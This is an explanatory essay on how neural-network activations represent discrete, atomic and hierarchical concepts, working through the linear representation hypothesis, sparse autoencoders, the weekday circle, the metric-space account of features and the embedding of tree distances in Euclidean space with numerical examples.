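# Discrete and atomic concepts in model activations: points, distances and the limits of manifold accounts

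## What does it mean for a concept to be a point, a direction or a manifold?

A discrete concept has separate values with nothing in between. For example, a text either mentions the Eiffel Tower or does not, and an animal may be a mammal, a bird, a reptile or a fish. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, look for such concepts in a network's activations, the numbers it computes between its input and its output. They have usually assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of those numbers. A growing body of work instead describes concepts as manifolds, such as curves, loops and surfaces. In mathematics, a manifold is a set that looks locally like a line, a plane or a flat space of higher dimension. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, collects dozens of reported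 cases and calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable". Most of its examples, such as years, colours and the position of a car on a hill, have a natural order or vary smoothly. Species, proper names and yes-or-no properties do neither, and it is much less clear what researchers can learn about them from a network's geometry.

### Activations, directions and probes

At each layer, and for each position in the input (in a language model, roughly each word), the network computes a list of numbers called the activation. In a mid-sized language model, the list has several thousand numbers. We can treat these numbers as coordinates, so the activation is a point in a space with that many dimensions. For example, suppose a tiny network computes the three-dimensional activation (3, 4, 0) when given a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. Its length is 5, since 3² + 4² = 25, and it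 points in the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), a vector of length 1.

Cosine similarity compares two activations by direction alone. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0), which point the same way; 24/25, or 0.96, for (3, 4, 0) and (4, 3, 0); and 0 for (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 2), which are at right angles.

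According to the linear representation hypothesis, each concept has a fixed direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the few concepts present, each multiplied by a strength. If the Eiffel Tower has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) and Arabic text has the direction (0, 0, 1), an Arabic sentence about the Eiffel Tower might have the activation 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 2). In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts work this way, from a weak version, that some do. They find good support for the weak version and several counterexamples to the strong one, and conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation.

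Part of that support comes from linear probes. A linear probe is a list of weights, fitted on labelled examples, that turns an activation into a single score. With the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation (3, 4, 2) scores 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so a probe with a threshold of 2.5 would classify the Eiffel Tower as present. A successful probe shows that the information can be read from the activations, but it takes an intervention to determine whether the network uses it.

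The best probe for a concept need not point along the concept's own direction. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes representation vectors from probe vectors. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (0.6, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, 0) would score 0.6 on a happy text with no cat in it. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) would score 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy".

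We would expect overlaps of this kind if networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which is the superposition hypothesis. Suppose three features in a plane have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120° apart, and each has strength 4 when present. If only the first is present, the activation is (4, 0). A probe along the first direction reads 4, and probes along the other two read −2, which a threshold at zero rejects. If only the second and third are present, the activation is (−4, 0) and their probes read 2 each, which is half the true strength but still positive. If all three are present, the activation is (0, 0), the same as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only when features are sparse, meaning that few of them occur in any one input. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a mathematical argument that, under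 suitable sparsity, the number of features that one layer can hold and later layers can still read grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small, separate network meant to undo the superposition. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. Each learned unit, with its direction, is called an SAE latent. Many papers call it a "feature", which is easily confused with the concept it may or may not match. Training penalises the reconstruction error plus, in the standard version, the total of the latents' strengths. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation (3, 4, 2) can be written exactly as 3, 4 and 2 times the first three directions, for a total strength of 9, or as 5 times the fourth plus 2 times the third, for a total of 7. The penalty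 favours the second, which happens to be the reading "Eiffel Tower, in Arabic".

### A direction that can turn

All of this suits concepts that are present or absent to some degree. A colour also has a hue. To make room for that, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, state a multidimensional version of the linear representation hypothesis. With a(x) for the activation on input x, it reads

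a(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) uᵢ(x), where sᵢ(x) > 0 and uᵢ(x) has length 1.

The sum runs over the features present in x. A feature here is a concept together with the values it can take, such as colour with its hues (formally, Modell and colleagues define it as a set equipped with a distance). The strength sᵢ(x) measures how much of the feature is present. The unit vector uᵢ(x) stays within a subspace belonging to that feature, and its direction there depends on the value, so it points in different directions for red and green.

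If the unit vector uᵢ(x) is the same uᵢ for every input, the formula becomes a(x) = Σᵢ sᵢ(x) uᵢ, a sum of fixed directions with varying strengths, which is the ordinary hypothesis. The two versions therefore agree for atomic features, which have only one value and so a constant unit vector. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related formula in which an activation is a sum of points, one from each of several manifolds. That formula reduces to the ordinary hypothesis when every manifold is a ray, a half-line from the origin.

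The formula also removes an apparent conflict between points and directions, since both can describe the same atomic feature. The feature traces out a ray as its strength grows, and dividing out the strength leaves a single point on the sphere of unit vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the two differently, treating attributes as directions and the objects that have them as points. An object such as "penguin" has the attribute "can swim" if its point lies far enough along that attribute's direction. The attribute therefore picks out the region on one side of a flat boundary, and "bird that can swim" picks out the overlap of two such regions.

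### The circle of weekdays

The standard example of a concept that fits no single direction comes from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE latents by the cosine similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and viewed the result in two dimensions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group represented the days of the week in order around a circle. If the days were equally spaced, cosine similarity would fall with the number of days between them, counting the shorter way around the week, from 0.62 for neighbouring days (51° apart) to −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart.

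Engels and colleagues then tested whether the models use the circle. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", and the models answered 31 and 29 correctly. At the position of the starting day, they replaced the circle coordinates with those of another day and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. This intervention is stronger evidence than a picture or a probe, but the result does not hold for every model or task. GPT-2 has the circle but answers only 8 of the 49 prompts correctly. Goodfire reports that Llama 3.1 8B works out "August plus six months" by converting August to 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting that back to February. The circles used in this calculation represent numbers, so the role of the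 calendar circle is in doubt.

Whether the weekday circle contradicts the linear representation hypothesis depends on what "linear" means. Engels and colleagues regard the circle as linear in the sense that it lies roughly in a plane and a linear probe can read its two coordinates, but it does contradict the claim that one direction per concept is enough. The flat circle is also a simplification, since Modell and colleagues showed that the same activations in Mistral 7B weave up and down through a third dimension.

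Discussions of manifolds often conflate two questions: whether a concept has finitely many values, and whether those values have neighbours. Weekdays show the difference. There are only seven, and Engels and colleagues note that their activations cluster at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between adjacent days, yet Tuesday is still next to Monday and not next to Friday. Temperature also has neighbouring values, but they form a continuum. The classes of animals are few and have no order. Surnames have no order that matters either, but new ones can always appear.

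Finding that weekdays form a circle shows which days are neighbours, but not whether the positions between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues looked between the days and found that "very early" and "very late" shift a day's activation towards the previous and the next day. But *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found shifts of similar size from phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", and concluded that the weekdays behave like seven discrete states arranged in a circle.

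Current manifold methods need a concept's values to have an order, but the values don't have to be continuous. The common procedure averages the activations for each value and runs a smooth curve through the averages, which requires an order to connect them in. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that locate concepts in activations, could apply such curves to days and years but not to animals, which had no order. It left unordered concepts to future work.

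### Four kinds of concept without a continuum

Concepts that do not vary continuously fail to do so in different ways, and evidence about one kind often says little about another.

- Atomic features have a single value and can only be present or absent. Modell and colleagues give floppy ears, the Eiffel Tower and "is in Arabic" as the examples commonly cited. Strength can vary; nothing else can.
- Unordered categorical concepts have several values that exclude each other and come in no sequence, such as the breed of a dog.
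- Hierarchical concepts have nested values: a spaniel is a dog, and a dog is a mammal. Spaniels are closer to poodles than to trout, so the values do have near and far relations, but the relations form a tree and not a line or a circle.
- The identity of a particular object is a matter of which one, as opposed to what kind. If a coin is in one of two boxes, the boxes may be alike in every property, and "the first box" in one story has nothing to do with "the first box" in the next.

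How we classify a set of concepts depends partly on the question we are asking. For example, mammal, bird, reptile and fish form a flat list if we ask only whether two animals belong to the same class, but they are part of a tree if we ask how closely the animals are related.

Dog breeds are a hard case for the idea that every concept has its own shape. Engels and colleagues count a multidimensional feature as genuine only if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. They give the example of a code for dog breeds with one dimension per breed, where exactly one entry is 1 and the rest are 0. This code fails the second condition because it splits into features such as "is a poodle" and "is a spaniel", which never occur together. On this definition, an unordered category is a set of mutually exclusive atomic features, and the set as a whole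 has no geometry worth studying. This applies to dog breeds only if a network actually stores them this way, which is an empirical question.

A sum of feature vectors also doesn't record which features belong to the same object. The sum of red, square, blue and circle is the same vector whether the square is red or blue. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for this kind of reason that an account based on feature vectors is incomplete until it explains how networks combine them to represent relationships.

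Categories are technically manifolds already. A finite set of points is a manifold of dimension zero, because each point has a neighbourhood that contains no other point. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) accordingly starts its list of concepts with one that is merely present or absent, then moves on to intervals, which become curves, and circles, which become loops. But topology ignores stretching and bending, so the only topological difference between finite sets is how many points they have. Seven weekdays and seven unrelated surnames are topologically the same. The dispute is therefore over whether the distances between the points mean something, and whether the space between them does.

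Researchers do not always make clear how much they are claiming when they use the word "manifold". Bhalla and colleagues admit in a footnote that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They mean curved, low-dimensional structures on which activations appear to lie, and take the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) criticises recent work for still applying the word to statistics about distances between nearest neighbours, without recovering shortest paths, curvature or topology.

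### Why a point shows up as a cloud

Nobody observes the ideal point, because even if the Eiffel Tower has one fixed direction, the activation on any real sentence also contains the language, topic, grammar and whatever else the network represents at that position. In the three-dimensional example, (3, 4, 0), (3, 4, 2) and (1.8, 2.4, 1) all contain the same atomic feature, at strengths 5, 5 and 3, with different amounts of Arabic. Over many sentences, the feature appears as a cloud, stretched along its own direction by the varying strength and spread sideways by everything else. Engels and colleagues saw the effect of strength in their circles. The main axis of variation was an intensity that changed the radius, so the whole figure looked more like a cone.

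*Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) borrows the term "point-cloud manifold" from neuroscience for the collection of all responses to different inputs from the same category. The collection looks like scattered dots because any experiment samples only a few of those responses.

Gupta and colleagues measured how large the clouds are. They took 32,799 short excerpts of web text, each ending in a weekday, and recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activation at the weekday. Activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 times the radius of the weekday circle, and neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart, so the clouds overlapped. They then replaced the weekday in every excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions, which removes the effect of the preceding text that all the days share. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate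 clusters appeared. Most of the scatter had come from context, which shifted the seven days together and hardly changed their arrangement.

Researchers usually estimate the ideal point by averaging the activations in the cloud. This estimate is fair only if the contexts match across categories. If most of the sampled sentences about the Eiffel Tower are in French and most of those about Big Ben are in English, a large part of the difference between the two averages will come from the difference in language.

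## What does the metric-space account say about atomic and categorical concepts?

The formula in which each feature adds a unit vector whose direction can change is part of a larger theory by Modell and colleagues. They wanted to explain why a feature with many values would form a curve or a loop in activation space, and what distances along that curve mean. Their definition of a feature also covers concepts with one value or a few separate values, so we can work out what the theory implies for those.

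### Features as metric spaces

A metric space is a set together with a metric, which is a rule giving the distance between any two elements. The distance from an element to itself is 0 and all other distances are positive. Distances are the same in both directions, and a detour through a third element is never shorter than the direct route. Modell and colleagues define a feature as a metric space and list three types:

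- An atomic feature is a set with one element.
- A hierarchical feature is a discrete set with a tree distance, such as the number of steps between two animals in a classification.
- A continuous feature is an interval, a circle or a space of higher dimension, with a distance such as the number of years between two dates.

Unordered categories fit the definition, although they are not on the list. The discrete metric puts any two different values at distance 1. A tree with one root and a branch for each value gives nearly the same result, since any two different values are two steps apart.

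An atomic feature has only one value, so its metric contains almost no information. The only distance is 0, from that value to itself. "Absent" is not a second value, because an absent feature adds no term to the sum. The feature's strength is not part of the metric space either.

The definition also gives no distance between two atomic features, because each has its own space. If the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre are separate features, we should expect only that their directions are nearly perpendicular, as the theory generally expects of different features. If they are two values of one feature, "Paris landmark", there must be a distance between them. The definition has no rule for choosing between these descriptions.

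*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) formalises the ordinary linear representation hypothesis, with one fixed direction per feature, and does not use distances between the values of a concept. Four classes of animal would be four features. Its main theorem is that if a sparse system of features and directions exists and the inputs are rich enough, the whole system is "rigid".

### From topology to length

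Modell and colleagues build their theory on two hypotheses. One, the continuous correspondence hypothesis, is that a feature's unit vector depends only on the feature's value, that different values have different vectors, and that a small change in the value produces a small change in the vector. Formally, if Z is the set of values, and the feature has value z(x) and unit vector u(x) in input x, then u(x) = φ(z(x)) for some continuous one-to-one map φ from Z to the unit sphere.

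The metric-space account also assumes that Z is compact, which roughly means closed and bounded. A standard theorem then implies that the inverse of φ is continuous too, so Z and its image have the same topology. An interval becomes a curve that never crosses itself, a circle becomes a closed loop, and m separate values become m separate points.

The curve may still bend through many dimensions. Modell and colleagues suggest that bending is useful because much of the computation between layers is linear. A simple arc is enough if a network only needs to read a number z between 0 and 1. A curve that winds through p + 2 dimensions is enough for a linear readout to compute any polynomial in z up to degree p.

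The second hypothesis connects cosine similarity to distance, but only for values that are close together. For some radius ε > 0,

cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²) whenever d(z, z′) ≤ ε,

where d is the metric and g is a smooth function that decreases at zero, so g′(0) < 0. Nobody needs to know g, and ε can be as small as we like.

Together, the two hypotheses imply a theorem about paths. A path in Z is a continuous route from one value to another, and φ turns it into a path in activation space. If the first has length L(η) and the second has length L(γ), then

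L(γ) = √(−2g′(0)) × L(η).

The squared straight-line distance between two unit vectors with cosine c is 2 − 2c. For nearby values, c is approximately 1 + g′(0)d², so the squared distance is approximately −2g′(0)d², and each small step in activation space is about √(−2g′(0)) times the matching step in Z. The error vanishes as the steps get smaller, so adding them up gives path lengths scaled by the same constant. For an angle θ on a unit circle, the cosine is approximately 1 − θ²/2, so g′(0) = −1/2 and the constant is 1. Path lengths in activation space therefore equal the angles travelled.

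Straight-line distances between distant points on a bent curve can be misleading, but by the theorem, the length of the shortest route along the curve still matches that of the shortest route in Z, up to a choice of unit.

### Years, dates and colours

Modell and colleagues tested the theory on the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They used an SAE to separate the years from the rest of the activation and rescaled the results to length 1. They then linked each point to its ten nearest neighbours, the smallest number that kept the graph connected, and measured each point's distance along the links from the average for 1900. Ordering the points by this distance almost matched the order of the years, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.97 and a Spearman rank correlation above 0.99, where 1 means perfect agreement.

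Recent years were too far apart for the lengths to match a metric that counts the years between two dates. Modell and colleagues therefore tried log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019. On this scale, the gap between 1998 and 1999 is log(21/20), or about 0.049, which is nearly six times the gap between 1900 and 1901. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the graph. The logarithmic scale describes the data very well, but they chose it after seeing the simpler one fail, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Rank correlations could not have distinguished the two scales, because both put the years in the same order.

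The other two tests used text embeddings, lists of 3,072 numbers that an OpenAI model computes for a piece of text. For the dates of the year, distances around a circle of 365 days correlated at 0.97 with distances along the graph. For colours, a circle of hues was only "weakly plausible". Both results required projecting the embeddings onto a few main axes of variation. The discarded axes often had clear structure too, so the simple metrics describe a selected part of the embedding.

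Modell and colleagues modelled all three features as continuous, each as an interval or a circle. The inputs were finite, such as the hundred years of a century, but the theory treats them as samples from a continuum. This works when neighbouring values are close together. On a circle, the straight line between neighbours is shorter than the arc by about 0.001% for 365 equally spaced values, 3% for seven and 10% for four. None of the tests involved an atomic, hierarchical or unordered feature.

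### Four classes of animal

For finite sets, Modell and colleagues note only that m values give m points. The consequences below are not in their paper but follow from its definitions.

Suppose a network represents mammal as (1, 0, 0), bird as (0.8, 0.6, 0), reptile as (0, 1, 0) and fish as (0, 0.5, 0.87). All four vectors have length 1, up to rounding.

| Pair | Cosine | Straight-line distance |
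|---|---|---|
| Mammal and bird | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Bird and reptile | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Reptile and fish | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bird and fish | 0.30 | 1.18 |
| Mammal and reptile | 0.00 | 1.41 |
| Mammal and fish | 0.00 | 1.41 |

Continuity adds no restriction here, because it only constrains values that are arbitrarily close together, and no two different values in a finite set are. Every one-to-one map from the four classes to unit vectors is therefore continuous. The continuous correspondence hypothesis still requires that all inputs of one class share a direction and that different classes have different directions. But it would hold for any of the 24 ways of assigning the four classes to the four vectors, and for any other positions of the vectors on the sphere, as long as no two coincided. The topology of a finite metric space depends only on the number of values in it.

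The cosine hypothesis becomes empty for a similar reason. Under the discrete metric, different classes are at least 1 apart, so we can choose ε = 0.5. Each class is then within ε only of itself, with distance 0 and cosine 1. Both g(t) = 1 − t and g(t) = 1 − 5t therefore satisfy the condition, however we arrange the four vectors. The theorem's constant would be √2 with the first function and √10 with the second, so the unit of length is also arbitrary.

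For the four classes, the theorem reduces to 0 = 0. A continuous path cannot jump between classes, so a path that starts at "mammal" stays there and has length 0. Its image in activation space also has length 0. The theorem therefore holds, but it places no restriction on the distances between the classes.

A tree distance does not help if the set contains only the named classes, because any two classes are still at least one step apart. The theorem would have content if we filled in the branches, so that a path could run continuously from "dog" to "spaniel". Every point along the branch would then have to be a possible value of the feature, and it is hard to say what an animal a third of the way from "dog" to "spaniel" would be.

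Earlier versions of the theory separated the two cases more clearly. *Matrix factorisation and the interpretation of geodesic distance* (2021) related path lengths in data to path lengths in an underlying space of values. Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy (2022), in *Discovering latent topology and geometry in data*, proved a more general result, but assumed that the space of values was a smooth manifold. They used three elements under the discrete metric as an example of shared topology, conceded that it "might seem trivial", and pointed out that the smooth version of the correspondence is meaningless in that case. The later metric-space formulation covers finite sets but adds no information about them.

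The 2022 paper, published as *Statistical Exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, has a useful result for categories. When the underlying variable has finitely many values, the model becomes a mixture of clusters with one centre per value. The paper shows that, after standard dimension reduction, the data points gather around those centres as the number of measurements per point and the number of points grow at suitable rates. This explains why we should expect clusters, but not how they should be arranged. Whiteley and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with 5,000 newsgroup messages, whose topics they describe as discrete and hierarchical without an inherent geometry. Two main axes did not clearly separate the topics, but twenty axes followed by t-SNE, which distorts distances to make groups visible, worked much better.

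### Path lengths where there are no paths

The path-length estimate that Modell and colleagues use would not show any of this, because it returns a number for any set of points. Suppose we have 50 activations for each class of animal, in tight clouds around the four vectors in the table, and we link each activation to its K nearest neighbours. If K is at most 49, all the links stay within a class and the graph has four separate pieces. At K = 50, each activation also links to one outside its class. Mammals link to birds, birds to mammals, reptiles to birds and fish to reptiles.

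The graph is now connected, so the procedure stops increasing K. The shortest path from mammal to fish goes through bird and reptile and is about 0.63 + 0.89 + 1.00 = 2.52 long, while the straight-line distance is 1.41. From these numbers alone, a reader might conclude that animals lie along a curve from mammals to fish. If the four classes were equally far apart, small amounts of noise would determine which of them were linked, and two classes without a direct link would appear at least twice as far apart as two with one.

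Modell and colleagues warn that the graph is prone to short circuits, links that jump across a gap between two parts of a manifold, and that researchers often have to remove them by hand. When the values are separate, every link between two classes is a short circuit, and removing them all leaves four pieces with no route between them. Counting the pieces while K is small would be more informative, because well-separated classes stay unconnected until K reaches the number of examples in a class.

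### Requiring the cosine condition at every distance

The cosine hypothesis does restrict finite sets if we drop the radius ε and require cos(φ(z), φ(z′)) = g(d(z, z′)²) for every pair. Under the discrete metric, any two distinct classes are at distance 1, so every pair must have the same cosine, g(1). The vectors in the table don't meet this condition, because their cosines range from 0 to 0.8. Four perpendicular directions meet it, with a cosine of 0 for every pair, and so do the corners of a regular tetrahedron centred on the origin, with a cosine of −1/3. For m classes, the hypothesis predicts that all m(m − 1)/2 cosines are equal, which an experiment could refute.

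Other metrics lead to weaker predictions. Suppose a tree groups mammals with birds as warm-blooded animals, and reptiles with fish as cold-blooded ones. The distance is then two steps within a group and four steps between groups. The condition requires the two pairs within groups to share one cosine and the four pairs between groups to share another. If all six distances were different, we could fit any six cosines with some function g. To make a prediction, we would also have to require that g decreases, so that more distant classes have lower cosines.

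This is a stronger assumption than Modell and colleagues make, and their results are a reason for caution. In the embeddings of dates, cosine similarity did not seem to match the circular metric at large distances. The theory required only the short distances to match, but a set of categories under the discrete metric has no short distances. Whether the condition holds for categories is therefore a separate empirical question, and so is the question of which metrics activation space can accommodate.

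A result for trees covers every pair of values and does not depend on continuity. In *Hierarchical clustering with dot products recovers hidden tree structure* (Gray, Rubin-Delanchy and colleagues, 2023), each node of a tree has a random vector. A child's vector equals its parent's vector plus a random step with mean zero, and the steps on separate branches are independent given the vector at the node where the branches split. The height of a node is the expected squared length of its vector, divided by the number of dimensions.

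Under these assumptions, Gray and colleagues prove that the expected dot product of two vectors, again divided by the number of dimensions, equals the height of their most recent common ancestor. The expected squared distance, divided in the same way, equals the distance down the tree to that ancestor and back up. Suppose mammal, bird, reptile and fish all have height 4, the warm-blooded node has height 3, the cold-blooded node has height 2 and the root, "animal", has height 1. With this scaling, the expected dot product of mammal and bird is 3, and their expected squared distance is 4 + 4 − 2 × 3 = 2. The values are 2 and 4 for reptile and fish, and 1 and 6 for mammal and fish.

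Gray and colleagues estimate the heights by repeatedly merging the two clusters with the highest average dot product and reading the heights from the merges. If every estimated dot product is accurate to within half the length of the shortest branch, the error in the recovered heights of common ancestors is no larger than the error in the dot products. On real data with labelled hierarchies, the method recovered the trees better than several standard clustering methods. To apply it to a language model, we would have to assume that activations at least roughly follow the model of independent steps.

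### Where the metric could come from

The tree method learns branch lengths but assumes that there is a tree. Modell and colleagues start from a human guess about the whole metric and acknowledge that this would not scale to large numbers of features. They describe learning the metric as an unexplored alternative, but note that the result would still have to be interpretable to people.

*Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell's follow-up, drops the metric from the definition of a concept, leaving only a topological space. Its method, the Manifold Probe, finds the functions of a concept's value that a linear readout can predict best from the activations. It then finds the direction in which the network represents each function.

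Modell applied the probe to activations from Llama 2-7b for the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books and the names of 17,381 places in the United States. The training labels were release dates and map coordinates, but many of the functions picked out single decades or states after a rotation that makes them easier to interpret. A continuous concept can therefore support categories that a linear probe approximately separates. Modell also added the estimated vector for a chosen year to the model's activation, and the model's answers about release dates shifted towards that year, which is evidence that the model uses the manifold.

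No one has published a test of the probe on an unordered concept. It relies on smooth curves and penalises sharp bends, neither of which makes sense for classes of animal. The general method allows other functions, so we could replace the curves with one yes-or-no function per class and drop the penalty. If we fitted every independent function of the four classes, the formula for the estimated points would return the average activation for each class minus the overall average. The learned metric would then be the distances between these class averages, which we could compute without the probe.

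Distances can also come from the model's behaviour. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares activations in Llama 3.1 8B with the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers. It takes the square root of each probability and measures distances between the resulting vectors. For sequential concepts, distances along a curve through the average activations approximately matched distances along a curve through the average outputs. Straight-line distances in activation space matched less well.

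Unlike the curves, the distance between two sets of probabilities does not require an order, so we could calculate it for animals too. The result might be uninformative, because a model that answers confidently would produce the discrete metric however its activations were arranged. For example, if the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, every pair of classes is 1.25 apart, close to the maximum of 1.41.

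Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, instead compare several candidate metrics, including the discrete one. For each candidate, their method looks for a linear map into three dimensions that makes the distances between activations match the candidate's distances. It then measures the remaining mismatch on held-out activations. They gave the models short texts about three people and the dates of events in their lives. For questions about who did something first, a circle generally fitted the dates best. When the models were asked who was born in a particular season, the discrete metric fitted best in all eight models tested.

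The activations in this comparison came from the end of the prompt, after the model had read the question, so the best metric for the same dates depended on the task. This complicates a definition that gives each feature a single metric. The choice between candidate metrics was also often close, and Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated resampling to separate them. They note that their method can only compare metrics that someone has already proposed.

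The success of the discrete metric for seasons is weaker evidence of equal distances than it appears, because the linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. It can turn any four points that do not lie in one plane into a regular tetrahedron, whose corners are all equally far apart. It could do this to the four animal vectors in the table, even though mammal and bird are less than half as far apart as mammal and fish. A good fit shows that the four seasons form compact groups that a linear map can place at equal distances, but the distances between those groups in the original activations could be very unequal.

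## Which distances suit a set of categories, and can activation space reproduce them?

The metric-space account is compatible with any arrangement of separate categories, so it doesn't determine how far apart a network should place "mammal" and "fish". We can propose distances between the concepts and check whether the activations match them. But activations are points in Euclidean space, where distance means straight-line distance, and some sets of distances don't match any arrangement of points there. No network can reproduce those distances exactly, however well it has learned the concepts.

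### Equal distances

The discrete metric, in which any two distinct points are at distance 1, suits categories with no useful notion of similarity, such as surnames. It describes animals poorly if similarity matters, because it puts a dog as far from a wolf as from a trout.

Points at equal distances from each other form a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three points and a regular tetrahedron for four. To build one for n categories, we can give each category its own axis, so that the points are (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on. Any two points differ by 1 in two coordinates, so they are √2 apart, and dividing every coordinate by √2 makes the distance 1. This uses n coordinates, but each point's coordinates add up to the same number, so the points lie in a flat space of n − 1 dimensions.

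Placing n points so that they are all 1 apart takes at least n − 1 dimensions. If one point is the origin, the others are n − 1 vectors of length 1. The squared distance between any two of these vectors is 2 minus twice their dot product. This must equal 1, so every such dot product is 1/2. Now suppose a weighted sum of the vectors is zero, with weights that add up to W. Taking the dot product of this sum with the vector whose weight is w gives w/2 + W/2 = 0, so every weight equals −W. Adding up the n − 1 weights gives W = −(n − 1)W, so W and all the weights are zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent and need at least n − 1 dimensions.

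Researchers often subtract the average of all the points before comparing directions. For n perpendicular unit vectors, this leaves vectors of squared length 1 − 1/n with dot products of −1/n, so the cosine between any two is −1/(n − 1). This cosine is −1/3 for four classes of animal and −1/6 for seven surnames. Centring does not change the distances, so a negative cosine between two centred categories does not mean the network represents them as opposites.

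### Random directions are nearly equidistant

Google's language model Gemma 2B represents words in 2,048 dimensions, so at most 2,049 points can be exactly the same distance from each other. WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, has 82,115 noun entries. That is too many to be exactly equidistant in that space, but they could easily be nearly so.

Suppose we pick two unit vectors at random in d dimensions and choose the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. The cosine between them is then the second vector's first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.022 in 2,048 dimensions. The distance between unit vectors with cosine c is √(2 − 2c), or about √2 × (1 − c/2) when c is small, so distances vary by about 1%. Among 82,115 random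 directions, which form more than three billion pairs, the largest cosine would be about 0.14, and every distance would be within about 7% of √2.

Roughly equal distances between unordered categories are weak evidence that training arranged them that way, because random directions would also be roughly equally far apart. Unequal distances are more informative if they vary more than the distances between random directions would.

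### Tree distance and its square root

Tree distance suits nested categories such as spaniels, dogs and mammals, but it counts every step equally. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is arguably much larger than the step from "dog" to "spaniel". Real hierarchies are also not always trees. In WordNet, 2,213 noun entries have more than one parent (Anabalón, Garcés and colleagues, 2025, *The Geometry of Meaning*), so researchers have to choose which links to keep to make a tree.

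Even a tree with four nodes can fail to fit exactly into Euclidean space. Suppose "animal" has the children "mammal", "bird" and "fish". Each child should be 1 step from "animal" and 2 steps from the other children, so "animal" must be exactly halfway between "mammal" and "bird". It must also be halfway between "mammal" and "fish". "Bird" and "fish" would then both be at the point directly opposite "mammal", when they should be 2 steps apart. Coenen, Reif and colleagues give this proof in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) and conclude that simple chains are the only trees that fit exactly.

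In this example the problem comes from giving the general concept a point of its own. By themselves, the four animal classes from earlier, with distance 2 within the warm-blooded and cold-blooded groups and 4 between them, fit into three dimensions. We can put mammal at (1, 0, 0), bird at (−1, 0, 0), reptile at (0, 1, √14) and fish at (0, −1, √14). Classes in different groups are then √(1 + 1 + 14) = 4 apart.

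Every tree fits if we replace its distances with their square roots. For example, we can put "animal" at the origin and its three children at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each child is then √1 = 1 from "animal", and any two children are √2 apart. For a larger tree, we give each link its own perpendicular direction and place each child one unit from its parent in that direction. Two concepts m links apart then differ by m perpendicular steps of length 1, so by Pythagoras' theorem their distance is √m. A tree with n concepts needs n − 1 dimensions for this, one for each link.

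Coenen and colleagues also prove that no power below 2 works for every tree. Suppose "animal" is at the origin and its k children are unit vectors, each at tree distance 1 from it. At least two of the children must have a cosine of −1/(k − 1) or more, the value for a regular simplex, so their squared distance is at most 2 + 2/(k − 1). For distance to the power 1.5 to equal tree distance, every two children would need a squared distance of about 2.52. Four children can be that far apart, but five cannot, because their limit is 2.5.

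The perpendicular directions don't have to be planned, because random steps in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. Gray and colleagues also model a hierarchy by adding a random step to the parent's vector. In 2,048 dimensions, with normally distributed steps, the squared distance between two concepts would have a standard deviation of about 3% of its expected value. A network could therefore approximately reproduce tree distances just by building each concept's vector from its parent's.

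### Schoenberg's criterion

The mathematician Isaac Schoenberg found a general test in the 1930s. A finite set of points with distances d(i, j) fits into Euclidean space if and only if

Σᵢ Σⱼ cᵢ cⱼ d(i, j)² ≤ 0

for all weights cᵢ that add up to zero. Real points must pass, because for them the sum equals −2 times the squared length of the weighted sum of their position vectors.

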